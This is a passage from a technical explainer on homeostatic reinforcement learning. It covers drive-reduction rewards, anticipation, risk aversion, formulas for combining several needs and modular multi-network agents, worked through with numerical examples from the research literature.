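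The third experiment made drink scarce, with six food balls, two drink balls and a box blocking part of the view. All the robots had a varying α, but some also got an extra 40 units of hormone from the act of eating or drinking, regardless of any benefit to the body. Lewis and Cañamero compare this extra pleasure with that of food that simply tastes good. Four of ten robots died without the extra pleasure, three died when it came from the plentiful food, and one died when it came from the scarce drink. In a comparison arena with four balls of each colour, no robots died, with or without extra pleasure from drinking.

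Extra pleasure from the scarce drink makes sense because it encourages the robot to drink more before it leaves. More surprisingly, extra pleasure from the plentiful food also reduced average discomfort, from 57.6 to 52.2. Extra pleasure from drink reduced it to 50.1. Lewis and Cañamero suggest that a robot that eats for longer becomes much thirstier than it is hungry, and then drinks for longer when it finds water. Again, too few robots died to conclude much from the deaths. Lewis and Cañamero also acknowledge the risk that a robot could come to favour something pleasant that does little for its internal variables.

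### Looking ahead and learning sequences

Wawerla and Vaughan object that these rules respond only to the present, so they cope badly with what an agent loses when it switches tasks. Suppose a robot has a hunger of 50 and a thirst of 48, both growing by 10 points a minute. Water is one minute away, food is three minutes away, and the two are three minutes apart. With neither in view, the robot looks for food because its hunger is larger. Even if it walks straight there, its thirst is 78 when it arrives, and it dies on the way to the water. If it had gone to the water first, it would have reached the food with a hunger of 90 and survived, ignoring the time it takes to drink.

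No value of α can correct this choice, because both cues are zero. A designer could add a term for distance, but the robot would need a map. It would also have to predict how each trip would change both deficits, which is already a simple form of planning.

Long sequences of actions raise a different problem, because a deficit indicates what the robot needs but not how to get it. In the Nao, the programmers supplied the steps from searching to eating. Bryson likewise recommends a separate, hand-written plan for each goal, ordered from the last step backwards. In her example, an agent that wants a boiled egg eats a peeled one if it's available. Otherwise it peels a boiled egg, or gets one if there are none. The agent can skip steps if it finds an egg already peeled and repeat them if it drops the egg, but it can't discover a step that the programmer left out.

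Castro-González and colleagues kept the competition between motivations, but had Maggie learn which actions to take for the winning motivation, using the change in its overall wellbeing as a reward. Maggie could relieve boredom only by dancing, and could dance only if music was playing. At the start, it had no information about the effects of its actions. After a six-hour session, it rated dancing highest when it was bored and could hear music. When the music was off and it stood next to the CD player, it also rated playing a CD highly, even though playing a CD did not itself relieve boredom.

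## Drive reduction as a reward

Maggie learned how to relieve its boredom because its reward was the change in its own wellbeing. The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a similar idea about animals in 1943. In his theory, an animal has a need when its body departs from its best condition. Each need produces a drive, and the animal repeats whatever reduces that drive. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food because the food makes it less hungry. According to Keramati and Gutkin, this was the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s.

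Drive reduction theory couldn't explain why animals act in anticipation, before they have a deficit to reduce. It also couldn't explain why people work for money, or animals for a light that predicts food, when neither meets a bodily need. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk, but they show no interest in running for milk delivered straight to the stomach through a tube. Like the motivation formulas, the theory also didn't explain how an animal finds the right sequence of actions.

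Keramati and Gutkin kept Hull's definition of reward as drive reduction. Their agent computes how much each outcome reduces its drive, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds which actions lead to drive reduction. A light that predicts food acquires value in the same way as any other state that comes before a reward. Behaviourist psychology held that animals seek reward but defined reward as whatever animals seek. Defining reward as drive reduction avoids this circularity because an experimenter can measure whether a body is stable without knowing what the animal wants.

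### From drive to reward

The theory has two formulas:

drive = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

The sum runs over all the internal variables. If n and m are both 2, drive is the straight-line distance between the internal state and the set point. A higher n gives large deviations more weight, and m determines how strongly the needs affect one another.

With n = 4 and m = 2, drive at a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 1 is √(3⁴ + 1⁴) = 9.06. A meal that reduces hunger by one unit lowers drive to √(2⁴ + 1⁴) = 4.12, so the reward is 4.93, calculated from the unrounded drives.

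| Hunger | Thirst | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.06 | 4.12 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.73 | 9.85 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

The same meal gives twelve times as much reward at a hunger of 3 as at a hunger of 1, and a negative reward when the agent is sated. Thirst also lowers the reward from food. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern. Hungrier rats work harder for a pellet before they give up, thirst weakens learned responses for food, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

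These effects depend on the exponents. With straight-line distance and only one need, a one-unit meal earns a reward of 1 whether hunger is 3 or 30. With m = 1, the needs add up separately, so thirst has no effect on the value of food. The 2014 paper therefore requires n > m > 1. The 2011 paper gives the condition as m > n > 2, which must be a slip, because a meal would then earn less as hunger grows. With n = 3 and m = 6, it would earn 1 at a hunger of 1 but only 0.27 at a hunger of 4.

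The reward also depends on portion size. If hunger is the only need, drive is the square of the deficit when n = 4 and m = 2. At a hunger of 3, a portion of one unit gives a reward of 5, two units give 8 and three give 9. Larger portions overshoot, so the reward falls to 8 for four units, 0 for six and −7 for seven. Earlier learning models multiplied the deficit by the size of the outcome, so doubling the portion always doubled the reward. Keramati and Gutkin show that this multiplication approximates their own formula when portions are small. To tell the two apart, they suggest offering slightly deprived animals larger and larger portions to see whether the value eventually falls.

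Because the reward depends on the internal state, the agent has to learn the value of each action for each combination of internal and external state. Animals don't always do this. An animal that knows a lever delivers food can revalue the lever when its hunger changes, but a habit stores only a value for pressing, not what pressing brings. Keramati and Gutkin propose that for habits, the animal approximates the revaluation by multiplying all its stored values by the ratio of its new drive to its old one. Growing hunger would then invigorate water-seeking habits as well as food-seeking ones, as Hull's idea of a general drive implies. This approximation would help a robot little, because multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged. A robot that had learned to keep delivering on a full battery would still keep delivering on an empty one, but more vigorously.

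### Why maximising this reward minimises deviation

The central result of the theory takes two lines of algebra. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted total of the rewards is:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Each later drive appears twice, first with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and a slightly smaller weight. D₁, for example, contributes −D₁ + γD₁ = −(1 − γ)D₁. The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive as long as the agent discounts. The policy that maximises discounted reward is therefore the one that minimises the discounted sum of later drives.

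Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. The algebra also works for infinite paths, provided the drive is bounded. Because the result holds for every path, it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

Two three-step paths show the effect of discounting. Both start at a drive of 4 and end at the set point, but the direct path passes through drives of 2 and 0, while the detour passes through 8 and 6.

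| Path of the drive | Rewards | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 3.80 | 4 |
| 4, 8, 6, 0 | −4, 2, 6 | 2.66 | 4 |

Without discounting, the total reward doesn't depend on the path. The agent could let its drive rise to 1,000 on the way and still collect 4, because the rewards for bringing the drive back down would cancel the penalties for letting it rise. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with walking between two points on a hill, where the net change in height is the same by any route. They offer this as a reason why animals discount the future, and predict that an animal offered two outcomes, one that reduces its deviation and one that increases it, will first take the one that reduces it.

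An agent with this particular reward has to discount, but the argument is weaker evidence that animals discount for this reason, since a brain could also penalise the drive itself at every moment. The detour would then incur a larger total penalty than the direct path even at γ = 1.

Minimising deviation is also not the same as staying alive, as the choice between the fan and the cooler showed. The formula sets a specific penalty for death. If a run ends at step w, the total includes a last term of −γ^(w−1) × D_w, which equals what the agent would lose by staying at that final drive forever. A robot that stops with a flat battery is therefore penalised as if its battery had stayed flat forever. There is no such penalty if someone switches the robot off at its set point, because its drive there is zero.

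### A small change that removes the goal

A careful programmer might object that the second drive comes one step later and should be discounted too:

reward = drive before − γ × drive after

The total then becomes:

(D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + γ²(D₂ − γD₃) + … = D₀

Every term after the first cancels, so the rewards on both paths in the table above now add up to exactly 4 at γ = 0.9. In an infinite run, every policy earns the same total as long as the drive stays bounded, so the agent has no reason to prefer eating to starving.

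Reinforcement learning researchers know this cancellation from reward shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. A designer who wants to speed up learning can give the agent hints along the way, such as a bonus for getting nearer to a goal. The hints are harmless if each one equals γ times the score of the new state minus the score of the old one, because they then cancel over time and leave the best policy as it was. With minus the drive as the score, the hint is exactly the programmer's formula. Yoshida and colleagues point out that the homeostatic reward has a connection to shaping, and a little rearranging shows what it is:

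drive before − drive after = (drive before − γ × drive after) − (1 − γ) × drive after

The bracketed term is pure shaping, so only the last term, a small penalty for the remaining drive, determines which policy is best. For the first meal in the earlier table, with γ = 0.99, the reward of 4.93 is 4.97 of shaping minus a penalty of 0.04. The programmer's correction would remove that penalty, leaving a reward that favors no policy over another.

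A designer could therefore drop the shaping and penalise the agent at each step in proportion to its drive. The best policy would be the same, but the agent might take longer to find it. After a good meal at a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 1, it would still receive a penalty for a drive of 4.12, and would have to learn by comparison that other actions could have led to larger penalties. With the difference in drives as its reward, it receives a positive number straight away. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared the reward definitions from earlier studies on an agent that had to learn continuous control of its movements, and the difference in drives performed best.

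### Acting before the need arises

Animals' ability to anticipate had been one of the main objections to Hull's theory. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, animals received the same distinctive cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day their temperature fell significantly over the two hours after the injection, but over eight days this fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to start warming up when the cue appeared.

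Keramati and Gutkin simulated this with an agent that could respond to the cue by warming itself or doing nothing. The ethanol followed an hour later, and the reward for each choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Averaged over 500 simulated agents, the warming response became increasingly common and the fall in temperature faded. When the simulated injections stopped, the agents' temperature overshot its set point, as the animals' had.

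Their 2011 paper works out how much warming is best. Suppose cold is about to lower the agent's temperature by l degrees, the agent first raises it by k, and the temperature returns to normal one step after the cold. The rewards add up to:

−(1 − γ) × [drive at k above + γ × drive at l − k below]

If drive is the square of the deviation, the best amount of warming k before a fall of l degrees is γl/(1 + γ), which is close to half of l when γ is close to 1. For a fall of 2 degrees and γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is −0.36 for doing nothing, −0.40 for warming by the full 2 degrees, and −0.19 for warming by 1 degree. Warming by 1 degree gives the highest reward of the three because two deviations of 1 degree have a smaller sum of squares than one deviation of 2 degrees.

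Anticipation in this example depends on both the learning algorithm and a drive that rises faster than the deviation. If the drive rose in direct proportion to the deviation, being a degree too warm now would carry the same penalty as being a degree too cold later, and a slightly larger one after discounting. The agent would then never warm itself in advance.

Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that drugs that make an animal discount the future less will also make it anticipate more. They also predict that animals can learn arbitrary anticipatory actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. Theories of allostasis, as they read them, allow only reflexes such as shivering.

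### Risk, and learning near the edge

A drive that rises faster than the deviation also makes the agent averse to risk. With squared deviations and a hunger of 2, a guaranteed meal of one unit earns a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. An even chance of two units or nothing earns 4 or 0, which averages 2, although the expected amount of food is the same. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with a simulated agent that could stay in its compartment or move to another. Both compartments supplied as much energy on average as the agent used, but one was less predictable. The agent learned to prefer the more predictable one.

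This caution is fairly weak. The agent picks the safer of two options with equal averages, but it can still pick a riskier option with a better average.

Keramati and Gutkin argue that an agent can learn from experience alone without having to reach a fatal state to find out that it is bad. They started an agent 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge, and let it move one unit up or down on each trial. At first it moved at random, but it rarely kept going the same way for long, since the chance of ten consecutive steps in a chosen direction is about one in a thousand. Each time the agent returned to a level it had visited before, it was less likely to repeat a step that had brought a penalty, so it gradually drifted towards the set point. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point.

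The result is only partly reassuring. In a second test with 100,000 agents and 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61, so a fatal limit at 60 would have killed at least one agent. These agents could also take a step to reduce their deviation at any time, whereas the delivery robot loses charge while it explores and has to find a dock before it can recharge.

### When the agent misjudges an outcome

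Digestion may take hours, but the brain's dopamine neurons, which appear to carry the learning signal, respond to unexpected food at once. In the theory of Keramati and Gutkin, the reward therefore uses the taste-based estimate mentioned earlier, while the body responds to what the food really contains:

reward = drive(level) − drive(level + estimated effect)

next level = level + real effect

Basing the reward on an effect estimated from what touches the tongue resolves the objection about milk delivered into the stomach. The milk reduces hunger, but because it never touches the tongue, the estimated effect and the reward are both zero.

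Keramati and Gutkin tested the idea against an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or directly into the stomach. Animals that received water by mouth soon switched to the yellow key, pecking it more and more at first and then less. Animals that received water in the stomach never made the switch. The simulated agents did the same. Among agents that could taste the water, responding rose as they learned what the yellow key did and fell as their thirst disappeared. Keramati and Gutkin note that a classical learning model explains only the rise, and a classical model of homeostasis explains only the fall.

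Satiation, by contrast, depended on the actual amount of water received. Both the animals in McFarland's experiments and the simulated agents stopped after the same total, whatever share went directly into the stomach. An agent that received half of each portion by mouth learned to expect half a unit instead of a whole one, so it pecked more slowly and took longer to reach its set point. The theory predicts the same difference in speed for animals.

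The estimate is also the theory's weak point, because the proof that reward and stability coincide needs the estimated effects to be right on average. Saccharin can break this condition. If an agent with a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 1 mistakes a sweet but empty mouthful for a one-unit meal, it earns 4.93. Its hunger stays at 3, so the next mouthful earns 4.93 again. At γ = 0.9, an endless supply is worth 49.3. Real food and drink can never earn it more than its initial drive of 9.06, because every reward uses up some of the drive. Saccharin leaves the drive unchanged, so an agent that maximised reward would choose saccharin over food and starve.

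Animals can correct such mistakes to some extent. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, a difference they could not have detected by taste alone. The task is easier for a robot because its battery responds within minutes and its designer can compute the reward from the measured charge.

Overeating is harder to explain. During eLife's peer review of the 2014 paper, one participant objected that obesity and drug-taking plainly violate homeostasis, and asked whether this undermined the theory's basic assumptions. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, to the drive reduction. When drive is the squared deviation of a single variable from its set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the food's nutritional content. A bonus of 2 is equivalent to raising the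 set point by one unit for a one-unit food, but by only a quarter of a unit for a four-unit food. In their simulation, an agent that started 50 units below its set point returned to it on ordinary food, and settled above it on tasty food with the same nutritional content.

The bonus reproduces overeating, but the objection is still partly right because this extra reward is unrelated to the body's needs. The theory also doesn't account for the rewards of novelty and company, since Keramati and Gutkin apply it only to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system.

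### A reward that also depends on scarcity

Other researchers have made reward depend on the body with different formulas. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, in *Hedonic Value* (2013), simulated an agent with three internal variables (nutrition, stamina and restlessness) and three matching behaviours (eating, resting and interacting with objects). It wandered until it came across something, then had to choose a behaviour. One set of neural networks made the choice and another predicted future reward. Leaving aside a scaling factor for how often objects turned up, the reward was:

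(drive before − drive after) / drive after

The agent acted in three environments. In the ideal one, every object allowed all three behaviours. In the abundant one, objects were rarer and each allowed two. In the scarce one, they were rarer still and each allowed only one. After training, the agent needed an average of 11 behaviours to get from a random state of need to satisfaction in the ideal environment, 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one.

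The agent's strategy also changed with the environment. Its choice matched its most urgent need 72 per cent of the time in the ideal environment and 65 per cent in the abundant one. Both figures are high, given that it chose at random a fifth of the time to explore. In the scarce environment it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed. The two-resource robots showed the same opportunism, but this agent learned when to use it instead of relying on a designer to set α.

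Cos and colleagues credit their reward for this flexibility, but more probably the agent simply learned that waiting for the right object is a poor plan when objects are rare. The scaling factor can't be the cause, because within any one environment it multiplies every reward by the same number, which may speed up learning but doesn't change the best policy. Cos and colleagues also argue that an agent with a fixed reward for eating would eat compulsively and neglect its other needs, but they didn't simulate one, so the advantage over a fixed reward is untested.

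Dividing by the remaining drive means an agent could gain reward by repeatedly letting itself get hungry and then eating. Going from a deficit of 2 to a deficit of 1 gives a reward of 1, while going back from 1 to 2 gives only −0.5. Under plain drive reduction, getting hungry gives −1 and eating gives +1 a step later, so with discounting the agent always loses a little reward overall.

### A body that changes by itself

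Keramati and Gutkin's original agent had a convenient body, whose state stayed fixed unless the agent acted. It could eat its way to the set point and then do nothing forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the internal state drift all the time, and replaced separate steps with continuous time. The reward at each instant is then the rate at which drive is falling, and the result about stability becomes:

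discounted reward = present drive + ln γ × discounted future drive

The logarithm of γ is negative, so maximising the left side still minimises future drive. It is also close to −(1 − γ), the factor in the discrete-time version. For γ = 0.9, ln γ is −0.105 and −(1 − γ) is −0.1.

The simulated agent had access to each internal variable's distance from its set point, but not to the rules governing its body. It trained one neural network to predict how its state would change and another to estimate the total future deviation, then chose the action with the lowest estimate. It could walk, run, eat and sleep. Muscle fatigue stopped it first from running and then from walking, and after too long awake it could only sleep. By the end of training, it had learned where to go for each need, and when it lacked a resource, it estimated lower future deviation for places near that resource.

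Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tracked the internal levels of a similar agent. It had to find two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and started with very little of either. At first both levels fell below zero while it explored. By 6,000 iterations it was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, by 8,000 it was approaching the set point for the second, and in runs of up to 14,000 both levels stayed close to their set points. The simulation shows that the agent can learn to regulate itself, but not that it would survive while learning, because its levels could fall below zero without killing it.

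### Learning with larger networks

Homeostatic regulation now seems closer to classical reinforcement learning than the contrast between regulating a body and maximising a score suggests. A designer can write regulation as a single scalar reward and maximise it with standard algorithms, provided that both the reward and the policy take the internal state as an input, as they do at the junction. Laurencon and colleagues report an earlier finding by Yoshida's group that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

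Reading the internal state may still not be enough, as Yoshida (2025) found in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* with a very small problem. An agent had one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0. It lost 0.05 energy per step and died if its energy reached 1 or −1. At each step it could rest or try one of three feeding places. Only one place had food. Trying that place yielded food with a probability of 0.9, which raised energy by 0.12. The food moved with a probability of 0.01 per step.

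An agent that never eats dies after 20 steps. One that tries places at random gains 0.036 per step on average, which is less than it uses, so it still starves, but more slowly. One that has found the food and never stops eating gains 0.058 per step and dies from overeating after about 17 steps. To survive the maximum of 2,000 steps, an agent has to alternate between eating and resting, and find the food again about 20 times.

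The reward was 100 times the reduction in drive, minus a small penalty for any action except resting. An agent that observed only its energy did not survive long, and did well only while the food happened to stay in one place. Agents that also observed their own last action, and had a recurrent network to carry information forward, survived longer. An agent without a record of its last action can observe its energy rise and still lack the information about which place to return to. Observing the last four energy readings instead of one helped further, presumably because the reward depends on the change between two readings. An agent that received the reward itself as an observation learned fastest.

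Other work has moved towards realistic bodies. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) note in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis* that earlier studies kept to small problems. Yoshida and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to agents with rich sensory input and continuous control of their movements. Such agents can learn to move their whole bodies as a by-product, since they must reach food to eat it. They say the approach has worked on a real robot too.

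A designer can replace a long list of rules about when to eat, rest or explore with a short formula, but the resulting behaviour can be hard to foresee. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control*, a conference abstract from 2025, describes agents whose best strategy switched suddenly from one kind of behaviour to another as the set point moved, even though the environment stayed the same.

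## Combining several needs

Most of the agents described so far have only one body with which to meet several needs. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* lists charging, temperature control, housework and replacing parts among the demands that can conflict in a robot. A drive formula combines all the deviations into one number, so the formula's shape determines how far an agent will neglect one need to meet another.

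Plenty of one thing can make up for a lack of another if both supply the same process. If a robot has two battery packs wired to the same motors, 30 points in one and 10 in the other are as good as 20 in each. Economists call such goods perfect substitutes, and a plain sum is the right way to score them. Left and right shoes are perfect complements. Pihlakas (2025) points out in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that extra right shoes are worth almost nothing to someone with a single left shoe. Charge and cooling, like food and water, are much closer to complements than to substitutes.

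Even when needs are complements, an agent can neglect one for a while to meet another. A robot charging at the dock is neglecting its deliveries and perhaps its motors, which is fine for twenty minutes but may be a problem after a day.

### Five rules and two states

Suppose the robot's two needs are measured on the same scale, and a deficit of 7 in either is fatal. If the robot can finish a trip with deficits of 0 and 8 or with deficits of 5 and 5, it survives only the second outcome.

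| Rule (lower scores are better) | Deficits (0, 8) | Deficits (5, 5) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 8 | 10 | (0, 8) |
| Sum of squares | 64 | 50 | (5, 5) |
| Largest deficit | 8 | 5 | (5, 5) |
| Sum of exponentials, e^deficit | 2,982 | 297 | (5, 5) |
| First need, then second to break ties | 0, then 8 | 5, then 5 | (0, 8) |

Under the plain sum, where lower is better, the dead robot scores better than the living one. Weights don't solve this. If the second need counts double, the scores become 16 and 15, and the robot picks (5, 5). But it would now choose (8, 0) over (5, 5), because (8, 0) scores only 8, and die from a shortage of the first need.

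The sum of squares ranks this pair correctly but misranks others. It ranks (0, 8) as better than (6, 6), because 64 is lower than 72. It also becomes less reliable as the number of needs grows. Ten needs with a harmless deficit of 3 each add up to 90, a worse score than the 64 for one need at 8 and nine at zero.

A rule that scores a state only by its largest deficit avoids these mistakes for any number of needs, but reducing any other deficit doesn't change the score. The states (5, 5) and (5, 0) score the same, so a robot queuing for the dock with a charge deficit of 5 would have no reason to let its motors cool while it waits. Adding a small fraction of the sum of the deficits to the score would break such ties.

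None of these formulas contains the number 7. A designer who knows the fatal limit can rule out every state beyond it and apply one of the gentler rules to the rest. Lewis and Cañamero's geometric discomfort has a similar effect, because it reaches its maximum as soon as one variable reaches its limit.

Every rule in the table except the last also requires the needs to share a scale, which charge and temperature do not. With 40 points of charge, the delivery robot is 40 points below its set point. With its motors at 66 °C, it is 21 degrees above. The robot stops when its charge is 80 points below the set point, and its motors fail when they are 35 degrees above theirs. Dividing each deviation by the distance from set point to failure gives 0.5 for charge and 0.6 for heat, so heat is the bigger problem even though charge has the larger raw deviation.

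Even these fractions don't show how quickly each variable is approaching its limit. On a steep hill with a heavy load, the motors might overheat in three minutes, while 40 points of charge are enough for almost 27 minutes of driving. Minutes until failure would be a better common unit, but the robot would then have to predict its energy consumption and heating.

### Priority orderings and what they cost

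The last rule in the table is a priority ordering, in which a lower need matters only if the options are equally good for the higher one. Measured quantities are almost never exactly equal, so the lower need hardly ever counts. If charge comes first, the robot would accept any rise in motor temperature to gain another tenth of a point of charge, and it would have trouble leaving the dock because moving uses charge.

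Thresholds make the ordering more workable. Pihlakas describes thresholded lexicographic ordering, a 2021 proposal by Vamplew and others in which an agent first brings its safety objectives up to a set level and only then maximises its performance objectives. A designer can order needs in the same way. With a threshold of 6 on both deficits, (5, 5) passes and (0, 8) does not, so the robot correctly chooses (5, 5).

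A threshold can make the robot accept a large deficit in one need for a small improvement in another. Suppose charge comes first and its deficit is 6.1, while the motors are at their set point. The robot would let the heat deficit rise from 0 to almost 7 to bring the charge deficit down to 5.9, because that small change meets the threshold. When every available option fails a threshold, the designer still needs a rule for trading one failure against another. Pihlakas accepts this, and expects an agent to balance safety objectives against each other even where they take priority over everything else. Writing such an ordering as a reward is also a problem, because Skalse and Abate show that, outside trivial cases, no single Markov reward can give one total absolute priority over another.

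A strict order makes most sense when some needs become critical much faster than others. Motors at 79 °C can fail within a minute, whereas 10 points of charge last 20 minutes if the robot stands still, so the robot loses little by cooling down first.

Pihlakas suggests treating many safety objectives as soft constraints. An agent can trade these freely at first, but their weight grows exponentially with the deviation. The exponential rule in the table is one version of this. Unlike the sum of squares, it ranks (6, 6) as better than (0, 8), and it has no sudden jump at a threshold. However, it still adds the needs together. Eight needs with deficits of 6 total 3,227, while one fatal deficit of 8 and seven deficits of zero total 2,988, so the rule again ranks the fatal case as better.

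### Weights that follow scarcity

Fixed weights don't account for changes in how hard each need is to meet. Suppose deficits grow by 0.1 a minute and 7 is still fatal. If the robot usually takes 10 minutes to find water, it can wait until its thirst is almost 6 to set off. If it usually takes 40 minutes to find food, it has to leave before its hunger reaches 3. A hunger of 3 is therefore as urgent as a thirst of 6, and a robot that compares weighted deficits should count hunger double. Where food is always nearby, the same weight would make it go to eat far too often.

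The robot can learn such weights by keeping a running average of how long each search takes. *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) proposed a general framework for weights that change with experience. The framework represents the robot's goals, which may conflict, as drives. It keeps the levels of these drives comparable and adjusts their priorities during the robot's lifetime. The drives produce reward signals that existing reinforcement learning methods for several rewards can use.

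Coninx and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism*, applied the idea to scarcity. They took a model of the basal ganglia and added motivations that adjust to the density of resources in the environment. Girard, Cuzin and colleagues had already shown, in *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, that a robot with this type of controller could switch adaptively between several acts in a survival task. With the added motivations, the robot in a minimal survival task behaved more economically when conditions allowed, without lowering its chances of survival.

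They also found that what the robot had adapted to beforehand strongly affected its choice between two resources when one was more abundant than the other. This adaptation can hurt the robot as well as help it. After a week of plentiful food, a robot will give hunger a low weight. If the food then disappears, it will set off too late until its average catches up. An average that updated faster would adapt sooner, but a single unlucky search would distort it.

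If an agent learns a single value for each action that combines all its needs, those values go out of date when the weights on the needs change. An agent that learns separate values for each need can add them up again with the new weights.

### One learner per need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They simulated a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent started in the middle with four internal variables at 0.5, below their set points of 5. Each variable fell by 0.004 a step and rose only when the agent stood where the matching resource was. Resources never ran out and the agent could not die, but it had only one run of 30,000 steps to learn. It could see its four internal levels and the resource levels on its own square and the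 eight around it.

Both agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the discounted future reward of each action (its Q-value). The first agent had one large network, whose reward was the reduction in a drive computed from all four variables. The second had four smaller networks, one for each need, each with a reward that depended only on its own variable. It added the four Q-values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. The two agents had the same number of trainable parameters, about 1.09 million.

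Reinforcement learning agents normally need to make some random moves, or they may settle on the first tolerable policy they find. In these experiments, Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over periods ranging from a single step to 10,000 steps. The single network performed better with longer periods. The four-network agent did about equally well with any period, and when the reduction took a single step, it matched or beat the best single networks.

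Dulberg and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between needs. When hunger is strong, the network for food leads the agent to the food corner, and the network for water receives input from places it would never have led the agent to. Exploitation for one need therefore serves as exploration for the others, without a programmed source of randomness.

In another test, they changed the body halfway through the run by fixing the fourth variable at 20 from step 15,000 onward, a value neither agent had encountered before. Across 50 runs of each agent, the four-network agent kept its other three variables steady. The same three variables in the single-network agent were badly disturbed and showed no clear recovery.

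This result could come from the separate networks or from a difference in the two agents' drives. The single network used Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 4 and m = 2, so its drive was the square root of the summed fourth powers of all four deviations. Each smaller network applied the formula to one variable, so its drive was the square of that variable's deviation.

Suppose one need improves from a deviation of 2 to a deviation of 1 while the other variables, except possibly the fourth, are at their set points. The small network for that need receives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, whatever happens to the fourth variable. The single network also receives 3 if the fourth variable is at its set point. But if the fourth variable is stuck at 20, which is 15 units too high, the drive falls only from √(15⁴ + 2⁴) = 225.04 to √(15⁴ + 1⁴) = 225.00, and the single network's reward is about 0.03, a ninetieth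 as large.

Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed variable contributes no drive reduction of its own. But by their formula it also reduces the reward for every other need to almost nothing, much as thirst lowers the value of food in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The 2022 experiments did not include a single network whose reward was the sum of the four separate drive reductions, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the formula and how much from the architecture.

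The separate drives and the single network's drive can also rank states differently. For deviations of (0, 8) and (6, 6), the four separate drives add up to 64 and 72, so (0, 8) ranks better because its total is lower. The single network's drive is 64 for (0, 8) but 51 for (6, 6), which reverses the ranking.

### What adding up the learners leaves unsolved

Yoshida and colleagues describe this kind of agent as a set of independent sub-agents that compete to select an action. The competition works as a vote, because the agent adds up their Q-values. This still reduces several needs to one number, but only after learning, whereas the single network receives a combined number from the start. In the dispute over scalar reward, Vamplew and colleagues wanted to keep the objectives separate. The four networks do this while they learn, but the agent needs a common scale to choose an action.

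Adding Q-values can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose food lies to the left of a junction and water to the right, and the road straight ahead leads to a second junction where the agent can still turn towards either. The food network gives values of 5 for left, 0 for right and 3 for straight ahead. The water network gives 0 for left, 4 for right and 3 for straight ahead. Straight ahead has the highest total, 6, so the agent chooses it. But each 3 is correct only if the agent turns towards that network's resource at the second junction, and the agent can turn only one way. Going straight ahead therefore yields at most 3, while going left would yield 5.

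This mistake probably did little harm in the experiment, because the discount factor was only 0.5. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, so the networks' assumptions about the distant future hardly affected their values. Dulberg and colleagues chose 0.5 because the single network performed best with it. A robot planning a twenty-minute drive to a dock would need a much higher discount factor, and the error could then be larger. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the simple sum with a more sophisticated method, such as another learning agent that adjusts the weight of each need from moment to moment.

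The same four researchers published a longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2023). Across a variety of environments, agents with one learner per need again explored without imposed randomness and coped better with changing surroundings. They also continued to regulate themselves well as the number of conflicting needs increased. Based on their analysis, the researchers attributed these advantages to the built-in exploration and to a more efficient representation of the problem.

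A simple count illustrates the second explanation. According to *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, the computational burden of standard reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each need has ten levels, four needs have 10,000 combinations, but four learners that each track one need handle only 40 levels in total. In the 2022 experiment, however, every small network received all four internal levels as input, so it could simplify its task only by learning to ignore the three that didn't affect its reward.

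### Language models with two levels to hold

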